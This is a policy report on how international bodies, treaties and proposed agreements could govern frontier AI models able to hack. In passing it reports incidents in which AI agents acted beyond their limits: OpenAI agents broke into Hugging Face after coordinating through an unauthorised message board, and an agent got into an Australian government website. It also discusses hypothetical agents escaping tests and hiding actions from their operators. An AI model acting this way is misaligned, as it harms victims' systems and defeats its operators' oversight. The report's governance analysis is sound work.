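The approach comes under most strain in patching. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB estimates that a model can now turn a flaw into a usable attack in minutes or hours, work that once took experts days or weeks. Banks test each patch before installing it, because a bad one can stop payments just as an attack can. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more. If too many critical patches arrive together, a bank has to choose between leaving known flaws open and installing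 code it has not properly tested. Supervisors' rules are partly responsible, because they require much of this testing.

Faster testing would help, but not with systems so old that nobody writes patches for them. Buch told banks to replace these systems or, where they can't, to add protection around them. Replacing a core banking system can take years. The ESRB expects AI to favour defenders eventually but attackers in the short to medium term, so banks will be modernising while attackers have the advantage. This is the best reason not to treat resilience as a substitute for control of the models. Delaying a model's release gives defenders time, but bank supervisors have no power to order a delay.

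Some attacks would also be too broad for any single bank to handle. If a flaw affects a cloud provider or an open-source component that most banks use, they may all fail together even if each follows DORA perfectly. The ESRB concluded that for such simultaneous failures "there is no fully effective mitigation framework available". This is one of the most precise official statements that existing arrangements fall short, though it concerns the defense of the EU's financial system, not the rules for AI developers. The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB also calls DORA a "comprehensive framework" for managing technology risk, and Buch told banks that the law's requirements remained valid. This is compatible with the ESRB's conclusion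 about simultaneous failures because DORA mainly governs each firm's own preparations.

Smaller institutions will struggle more, since specialists and security tools cost them more relative to their size. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals use frontier models to attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms first. The large banks survive, but several crypto firms suffer heavy losses and some go bankrupt. Outside finance, many hospitals and town councils have neither a bank's budget nor a supervisor as demanding as the ECB.

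The IMF warned in May that attackers may seek out regions with weaker defenses, and that emerging and developing economies could be disproportionately exposed. The danger predates AI. In 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to the SWIFT payment network to steal $81 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, without having to breach the New York Fed's own systems.

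The IMF recommends more information sharing with poorer countries and more help with training and staff, but most of the action in 2026 took place in richer ones. The ECB's letter went to large banks in the euro area, the Five Eyes are five rich countries, and OpenAI framed its April plan around the needs of the United States and its allies. A central bank in a low-income country can read the Five Eyes' advice for free, but it would still need engineers to carry it out, and it would be competing for them with companies that pay far more.

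## What authority do existing international bodies have over frontier models?

A country that builds no frontier models and has few engineers to defend against them depends heavily on what other governments allow. About a dozen international bodies and agreements deal with AI or hacking. In theory, the UN Security Council could order every country to restrict a dangerous model. The others produce evidence, advice and voluntary standards, or bind governments to rules mostly written before models could hack.

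### The UN's scientists and its annual dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve as individuals, not government representatives. They summarise evidence but do not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026, is a yearly meeting where every UN member can speak, but it cannot bind any of them.

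The panel reacted fairly quickly to the summer's accidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that, as the General Assembly opened in September, the panel described the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Such an account is useful to governments with no evaluators of their own, but the panel cannot demand OpenAI's logs, so it depends on what companies, victims and outside researchers choose to disclose.

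The United States opposed even a panel with no powers. In February 2026 it and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members, and the General Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2.

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on how to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His proposed risk-management framework would leave authority with national governments. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill wants countries to use the framework to build their own safety institutions, which many lack. He said high-income countries have 500 computer security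 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

### The Security Council's September session

The UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or send inspectors, as it did in Iraq in 1991. It can also require every country to change its laws, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which ordered all governments to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could oblige governments to make developers test and secure cyber-capable models. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a decision, so the Council could not restrict American or Chinese models without both governments' consent.

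The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At a third, in September 2025, members disagreed about whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

On 23 September 2026, France, as president of the Security Council, called the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. The Council can use its strongest powers only against a threat to peace. If its members accepted that a model's hacking ability could be such a threat, they would have a legal basis for a measure like Resolution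 1540.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, spoke first. He said AI agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, saying they could slow down.

The heads of three American companies also addressed the Council, and each asked for more international cooperation. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could share new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological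 weapons, together with ways to verify compliance. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said companies might have to share complete records of what their agents did in an incident.

Delangue also told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because the model refused fewer requests than comparable American tools (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). No Chinese developer was among the speakers. Reuters had reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot would take part (Zhang, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, 2026), but Xinhua lists only Bengio and the heads of the three American companies. The Council therefore heard detailed requests from companies in only one of the two leading AI powers.

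While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. So at least one accident had already crossed a border, though the two countries involved are close allies.

The governments' replies differed widely. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each country to decide its own controls and insisted that any dialogue be between governments and work by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (in Chinese). Britain's foreign secretary said people would enjoy the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. France had called a briefing, which is held to hear speakers rather than to adopt a resolution. Even so, two of the permanent members whose consent a resolution would need had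 made clear that they did not want one.

### The G7, the G20 and the AI summits

The G7 has done more than most international bodies to set standards. In 2023 its members agreed a code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should assess whether a model could help someone discover and exploit vulnerabilities. Developers can publish answers to a common questionnaire through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both the code and the questionnaire are voluntary, and China does not belong to the G7.

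The G20 includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries. Its leaders endorsed general principles for AI in 2019, but it has no inspectors and no means of punishing a member. It does hold regular meetings of the leaders whose consent a global agreement would need.

Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure a global AI deal, and presents the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He argues that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On 30 November he said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. His proposed Manchester Compact would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human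 Control of AI at Center*).

Britain is a plausible broker because AISI has earned developers' trust and tests models from several countries. The plan still faces serious obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) (in Greek), relaying a Politico report, mentions American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. A compact that both the United States and China could sign in 2027 would probably have to be voluntary, but it might still be worth having if it led them to report accidents.

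The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although some members of Parliament want stronger oversight sooner (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). If the negotiations drag on, AISI will continue to depend on developers' goodwill.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which named cybersecurity as a particular concern. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. That promise helped spread the company safety frameworks described earlier.

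Later summits paid less attention to safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on AI's benefits for development and took place two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The Seoul promises also show that a summit can do little when a company changes its mind. Anthropic was one of the 16 companies that signed them, and its decision in February 2026 to stop promising unilateral pauses is hard to reconcile with them. Neither the South Korean hosts nor anyone else had the power to object formally.

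### The network of AI institutes

National AI institutes do most of the technical work. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. In 2025 members ran a joint exercise in testing AI agents, partly for cybersecurity, and compared how differences in language, tools and settings changed the results. This work is necessary because countries can't share a capability threshold if their tests produce different results for the same model.

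The network has no authority over developers. It can recommend a method, but an institute needs either national legal powers or a company's permission to test an unreleased model. Among the members, only the EU's AI Office has strong powers of this kind. China is not a member, so the network offers no routine way to compare members' results with those of Chinese evaluators. The British and American institutes could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 because its weights were public, but they could not have tested an unreleased Chinese model.

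### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States signed under President Biden, but China did not.

The convention requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. A country could decide that these duties justify strict rules for cyber-capable models, since a cyberattack on hospitals threatens people's rights.

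However, the convention leaves gaps that matter for such models. It excludes national defense and lets governments choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It also exempts research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The parties report to each other on how they carry out the convention, but their joint committee cannot inspect or fine developers.

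### Agreements on hacking and hacking tools

The older agreements on hacking have the advantage of already addressing the harm officials fear. Whether they apply to a model depends on whether they regulate an action, such as breaking into a bank, or the tool someone used to do it.

In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, with American and Chinese support. The actions they discourage include damaging other countries' critical infrastructure and knowingly letting anyone use a state's territory for wrongful cyber operations. If an American model attacked a foreign hospital, the victim's government could cite the norms when asking Washington for help. But they are a poor fit for accidents like OpenAI's, which began without the American government's knowledge, because the norm on territory covers only what a state knowingly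 allows.

Two of the norms come closer to regulating models. One is that states should promote the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, which maintainers need when a model finds a flaw. The other is that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. A government could read that as a reason to restrict a model that lacks adequate safeguards, but it could also argue that a general-purpose model is not a malicious tool, and nobody has the authority to settle the question.

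Cybercrime treaties go further by requiring countries to criminalize hacking and help each other investigate it. The main one is the Budapest Convention of 2001. The United States and most European countries belong to it, but China and Russia do not. The UN adopted a second treaty in December 2024. China and Russia were among the roughly 70 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. The UN treaty takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it.

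Both treaties also cover hacking tools. The Budapest Convention requires countries to outlaw the deliberate sale or distribution of a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes. A frontier model is neither designed nor adapted primarily for that purpose, but someone who retrained an open-weight model to break into banks and sold it to criminals would be much easier to prosecute. The convention also protects authorised security testing, so it would not stop legitimate uses of these models.

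Cybercrime law is especially hard to apply to autonomous agents because the offences require intent. Bengio was right that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a person had done them on purpose. But OpenAI's staff did not mean to break into Hugging Face, and a model can't stand trial. Unless prosecutors could show that somebody intended the break-in, they would need another law, perhaps one on negligence.

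### Export lists and commercial spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan and Russia, but not China. They maintain shared control lists by consensus, and each country applies them through its own law.

In 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software", programs that evade a computer's protections to extract data or take control. The controls cover systems specially designed to create, deliver or direct such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that the first version could have required a licence to email a colleague abroad about a flaw. In 2017 the members therefore exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

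A frontier model can produce intrusion software, but it is not "specially designed" to do so, and the arrangement generally exempts software that is already publicly available. The existing export-control entries therefore fit a specialised attack system better than they fit GPT-6.2 Astra or an open-weight model. The members could add an entry for the weights of models above some level of hacking skill, but Russia would have to agree. Any new entry would also need to protect the defenders who share findings from such models every day.

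The newest of these arrangements is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services, such as spyware for phones. Governments, companies and campaign groups take part. Under a voluntary code that followed in April 2025, governments should regulate the trade, punish abuse and choose their suppliers carefully.

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell vetted customers access to models that can do some of the work that spyware companies do. The Pall Mall code's ideas about checking customers and tracking how they use a tool would transfer quite easily to these models. The code's main weakness is that governments themselves buy the tools it covers, so they have mixed motives for restricting the market.

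### Powers compared

In the table, "no" means the body cannot do the thing itself or require its members to do it. A government may still have that power under its own law.

| Body or agreement | US and China | Set standards | Demand information | Inspect | Impose a penalty | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both can take part, but the US voted against the panel | No | No | No | No | Models, as a subject of study and discussion |
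| Security Council | Both, with vetoes | Yes, binding | Yes | Yes | Yes, sanctions | Models and their use |
| G7 | US only | Voluntary | No, developers report if they wish | No | No | Models |
| G20 | Both | Voluntary | No | No | No | Models and their use |
| AI summits | Both have attended | Voluntary | No | No | No | Models |
| Network of AI institutes | US only | Testing methods | No | No | No | Models |
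| Council of Europe convention | US signed, China did not | Yes, for governments | Reports from governments | No | No | Mainly use |
| UN cyber norms | Both endorsed them | Voluntary | No | No | No | Use |
| Budapest Convention | US only | Yes, for criminal law | Evidence, through national authorities | No | Through national courts | Use, and purpose-built tools |
| UN cybercrime convention, once in force | China signed in Hanoi, the US did not | Yes, for criminal law | Evidence, through national authorities | No | Through national courts | Use, and purpose-built tools |
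| Wassenaar Arrangement | US only | Shared export lists | Members exchange information | No | Through national export law | Purpose-built tools |
| Pall Mall Process | US signed the founding declaration, China did not | Voluntary | No | No | No | Commercial hacking tools |

Most international bodies that consider frontier models themselves lack legally binding powers. Binding treaties usually apply only after someone has attacked a computer or built a tool to do so. The UN Security Council is the exception, but its members have shown no sign of agreeing to use its powers.

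### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said his government would encourage the technology while watching it closely (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

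The United States accepts talks but rejects an outside authority. American companies build the strongest models, so early rules would fall mainly on them and, the administration fears, help China. Washington also needs shared authority less than other governments do. In June it showed that it could cut foreigners off from two models by sending one letter, a decision that an international body might have asked it to justify.

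China presents itself as the supporter of global governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for closer cooperation and equal weight for development and security, according to 尚 and 谭. On 14 September the Chinese authorities had released a third version of their AI safety framework, with an updated list of risks and recommendations for dealing with them. But in 尚 and 谭's account, Fu's speech contained only general principles and no limit on what a developer may build.

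China gives up little by holding its position at present. Any capability threshold near the frontier would apply to American models first, and the UN is a favourable forum for China because many of its members want access to AI and resent depending on American companies. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. China also has strong reasons to avoid intrusive checks. Inspectors who visited a Chinese data centre could learn how many chips the developer had and where they came from, which is information American officials are keen to have.

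The two governments disagree in public about whether global governance is desirable, but both have reasons to resist inspection. Each has companies with valuable secrets, and each wants to use AI in its military and intelligence services. A rule that allowed outsiders to examine unreleased models would require them to trust each other and every inspector.

### Talks between the two in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was small, but it showed that the two countries could accept a specific limit without creating an institution.

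Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels that followed. A more hopeful commentary by Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with putting AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

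In September, economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then visited Washington, and the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular exchange on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

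Neither announcement defined an incident or specified how quickly one side must tell the other about one. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts still thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

The channel could be valuable for incidents involving cyber-capable models, even though it is vaguely defined. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the victims, like Hugging Face in July, might not know whose model it was, and they could reasonably suspect the US government. A prompt message from Washington could prevent retaliation, provided that the developer had told Washington and that Beijing believed the message. American law does not clearly guarantee that Washington would be told, since California's reporting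 duty may not have covered the July break-in.

### Whether other countries should wait

One argument for waiting until the United States and China will join an agreement is that most developers of frontier models are based there, outside the reach of rules made by other countries. A treaty without them could also turn its signatories into a bloc, which might make it harder for either country to join later. The United States can also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

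Countries have nonetheless made useful treaties without the great powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet production and trade fell sharply. The treaty is weaker support for acting without them on frontier models, because many of the countries that signed had landmines of their own to destroy, while most of the governments that want rules for frontier models have no such models to give up.

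Shipping is a better precedent. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, and they can detain an unsafe ship regardless of where it is registered. Governments could similarly refuse to let companies sell a model in their markets until a trusted institute had tested it. But the port inspectors apply standards that most shipping nations had already accepted, and no equivalent standard exists for frontier models. Sales controls also wouldn't cover a prototype that never left an American laboratory.

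An agreement that takes three years to negotiate could arrive after several new generations of models. Countries can start with a smaller group and let others join later. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed the September Call for control of frontier models, roughly a dozen more than at its launch, according to UN News.

Whether governments should wait for the United States and China to agree should depend on the measure. Governments can train evaluators, accept each other's test results and share incident reports without either country's consent. To examine an American company's unreleased models, they need at least American cooperation, unless the company volunteers. Waiting for both powers makes most sense for limits on developing the models, because if either one stopped, it would have good reason to fear that the other had not.

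Britain has less reason to wait than its government's plan implies. Parliament could require developers to let AISI test any frontier model before they sell it in Britain, whatever the G20 decides. Developers might release their models there later, or not at all. But most already cooperate with AISI voluntarily, so the extra burden would be modest. Burnham would also have a working law to show the other leaders when he asks them to sign his compact.

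## What international rules have been proposed for cyber-capable models?

Politicians, lawyers, researchers and AI companies have proposed six main kinds of international rules. These range from little more than exchanging test results to requiring the United States and China to stop their companies at an agreed point. Most of the proposals address AI risks in general, so some fit cyber-capable models much better than others.

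| Option | The rule | Who would apply it | The model it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests and incident reports | Developers test by an agreed method, and countries accept each other's results and report serious incidents | National AI institutes and regulators | Chemical safety testing |
| Non-proliferation | Nobody may transfer dangerous model weights without a licence, and developers must guard them against theft | Export-control agencies | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear suppliers' export lists |
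| An international agency | Countries meet standards that a permanent body sets and reviews | The agency and its members | The nuclear, aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies |
| Red lines | Nobody may use AI in certain ways, or release models that behave in certain ways | National regulators and courts | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| A US–China arrangement | Each side holds back a much stronger model while defenders catch up | The two governments | Cold War arms control |
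| Limits on capability or pace | Developers stop at a measured limit until safeguards improve | Developers at first, perhaps governments later | Thresholds in company safety frameworks |

### Shared tests and incident reports

If countries accepted each other's test results, a developer could have a model tested once and sell it in every participating country. Chemical makers already benefit from such a system. Since 1981, members of the OECD have had to accept each other's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory followed agreed methods. India, Brazil and several other countries outside the OECD have since joined the system.

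*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier treaty proposals, recommends a stronger version, a treaty with a compute threshold above which auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* makes a similar proposal and insists on including China in the network, because otherwise only one side would judge whether a model is safe.

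The network of institutes is likely to grow even without a treaty. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Germany plans an institute inspired by Britain's AISI to supply technical expertise and help the government assess strategic risks. But institutes also have to get comparable results, and even AISI's own scores for Mythos Preview varied by a few points.

Mutual recognition can also spread one tester's mistake to other countries. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. The best answer to this problem is that countries can suspend recognition. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. A similar agreement on models should let any country withdraw its acceptance while it runs its own tests.

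Rival governments may also fear that sharing a good hacking test will help the other side get better hacking performance from its models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Hiremath, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification methods and shared protocols as among the more suitable subjects for cooperation. For instance, countries could agree on how to run a test and report the score while keeping their cyber ranges secret.

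Rules for reporting AI incidents need a definition of a serious incident that covers hacking. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition suits AI systems better than it suits frontier models, and that it could exclude a break-in that causes no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidance that counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. An international scheme that copied the Act's definition might miss an accident like the one at Hugging Face in July.

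### Non-proliferation

In June, Lagarde called for governance modelled on Cold War non-proliferation agreements, but offered no draft. According to The Next Web, the nuclear treaties succeeded because they gave adversaries a shared framework. For cyber-capable models, such a framework would include licences for transferring weights, minimum security against theft, and coordination between exporters, so that a buyer refused by one country could not go to another. Nuclear suppliers began to coordinate in this way after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

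The most detailed text is still the Biden administration's abandoned rule on closed weights, which gave easier terms to 18 allies and partners. It was an American rule that other exporters had not agreed to adopt.

The record on nuclear proliferation is encouraging. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now, partly because weapons material is hard to make and can be tracked. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* finds a partial parallel in chips, which are traceable and come from a highly concentrated supply chain.

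Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Fuel for most power reactors is below 5%, and weapons material is usually around 90%. Chips have no equivalent property to measure, because the same chip can train a translation program or a hacking model.

An even more important difference between nuclear weapons and cyber-capable models is that defenders may need the models too. A hospital, for example, may need a very good model to find the flaws in its own systems. Controls that keep these models from attackers can also keep them from defenders. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses the 18-day American shutdown in June to argue for something between inaction and a total cut-off.

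Non-proliferation also risks permanently dividing the world into countries that have the technology and those that ask for it. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, describes how shortages of energy, computing power, skilled people and money reinforce each other in the Global South. It wants rich countries to treat AI as part of development policy and to pay for poorer countries to participate in global negotiations. Leicht worries in *Locked Down* that restrictions on open models and a short list of trusted partners would give security agencies too much control.

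Supporters can reply that the nuclear treaty offered countries peaceful technology in return for restraint. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a mathematical model of this bargain, finds that sharing some advances in exchange for restraint can work only if the gap between the parties is neither too small nor too large. This seems plausible because a country far behind has little restraint to offer, while one that has nearly caught up needs little help.

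The bargain is therefore a poor fit for most of the countries now asking for rules, because they have no frontier models to give up. China has something to trade, because its developers publish the weights of capable models such as Kimi K3. In return, it would presumably want access to advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to deny it.

### An international agency

The heads of government who signed the September Call wanted to explore an international institution. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) publicly argued for one that month in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. They argue that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

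The existing bodies that an AI agency might copy work very differently.

| Body | What it checks | What can happen to a country that fails | Fit with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Whether countries divert nuclear material from peaceful uses | The agency reports it to the UN Security Council | Poor, since models contain nothing to weigh and the United States and China have vetoes |
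| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether national authorities supervise aviation properly | Other countries can ban its airlines | Good where a national regulator exists, which for frontier models excludes the United States |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether countries' laws and supervisors stop money laundering | It goes on a public list, and foreign banks treat its business as riskier | Fairly good, but mainly against weaker countries |

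The FATF is the least known of the three and perhaps the most useful model. The G7 set it up in 1989 without a treaty. It now has about 40 members, including the United States and China, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Its reviewers assess governments, which in turn supervise banks. An AI equivalent could review whether each country makes its developers test and secure their models, so it would not need enough experts to test every model itself.

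Shlomit Wagman, former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman says such a pact would not require the U.S. and China to trust each other.

Public lists would be hard to use against powerful countries, though. The FATF's 2016 review found serious weaknesses in how the United States identified the owners of shell companies, but the FATF never put the country on its list. An AI body would have even more difficulty because the country with the strongest models is also the one that others would least want to punish.

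The most complete treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further than any of these bodies. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while preserving access to today's safe applications. It includes the full text of an example agreement and a plan for reaching it in stages, since nobody expects countries to adopt it soon. An agency concerned only with hacking could have a much narrower role, such as keeping a capability threshold up to date and reviewing the national institutes that apply it.

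Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. History gives this view some support, but it also suggests that countries should prepare beforehand. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. They could move that quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had issued guidelines on the subject the year before.

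### Red lines

A red line prohibits a particular use or behaviour, whoever is responsible. The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, launched in September 2025. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, and to build on existing treaties and company promises. The text lists dangers but leaves governments to set the red lines. The organisers' examples include the uncontrolled release of hacking agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

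By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement and were very unlikely to do so before the deadline. Trump had rejected global control of AI, and Guterres was still only asking for talks about a non-binding framework. Amodei suggested a narrower version of the idea, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

A red line is harder to draw for hacking than for biological weapons, because almost everyone agrees that nobody should make biological weapons, while security staff write exploits every day for good reasons. Many toxic chemicals also have legitimate industrial uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them except when they are intended for permitted purposes and in quantities that suit those purposes. A ban on "AI for attack" could use the same test of purpose, but a company hosting a model usually can't see what a user intends.

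Governments could avoid this difficulty by setting limits on what models do and how developers release them. For example, no legitimate security test requires a model to copy itself onto strangers' computers or hide its actions from its own operator. Testers can look for such behaviour without knowing the user's motives. Such a rule would also have to cover accidents, since OpenAI's models crossed a line in July without being told to. It would therefore be less a ban than a duty to test carefully, with a penalty for failing to do so.

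### A deal between Washington and Beijing

A two-country deal would be quicker to negotiate than a global treaty and would cover most frontier developers. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, sets out the most specific version for cyber-capable models, as principles for the United States to seek at a summit with China. Both countries would refrain from targeting civilian infrastructure. When one country's new model passed a defined threshold above the best existing models, a "defensive catch-up period" would begin, and Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model took the lead. Closer cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace.

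A catch-up period would require what Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview. Like Project Glasswing, it would help most with software whose makers patch quickly.

The essay leaves open the difficult question of who counts as a defender. If only American companies and their partners could use a new American model, Beijing might see the waiting period as a head start for American hackers. China would benefit more if its software makers learned about flaws found in their products, but American officials would then worry that Chinese intelligence would learn about them too. Still, reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer usually helps defenders more than spies, provided the patch comes quickly.

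*Before parity* also gives the main reason to doubt that a deeper deal is possible. It compares China's position with the Soviet Union's early in the nuclear age and predicts no credible talks on control until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century.

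Waiting for equality may be a mistake. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier labs in the United States and China, most of them tied to the state, and expects agreement to become harder as commercial networks grow. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) sees the major powers beginning to agree about catastrophic dangers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is more pessimistic, as its title indicates. Both can be right, because the two governments can fear the same accident and still disagree about who should write the rules.

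### Is restraint rational?

In Just Security, Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly offer a two-part model for an agreement between the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

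RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two rational players end up with a result that both dislike. Contrary to a common view of the race, its first claim is that whether restraint makes sense depends on what a country expects to gain by racing while the other side holds back. The invented numbers below show why, with higher numbers being better for the country making the choice.

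| The country's choice | If the other side holds back | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is itself dangerous | 2 | 1 |

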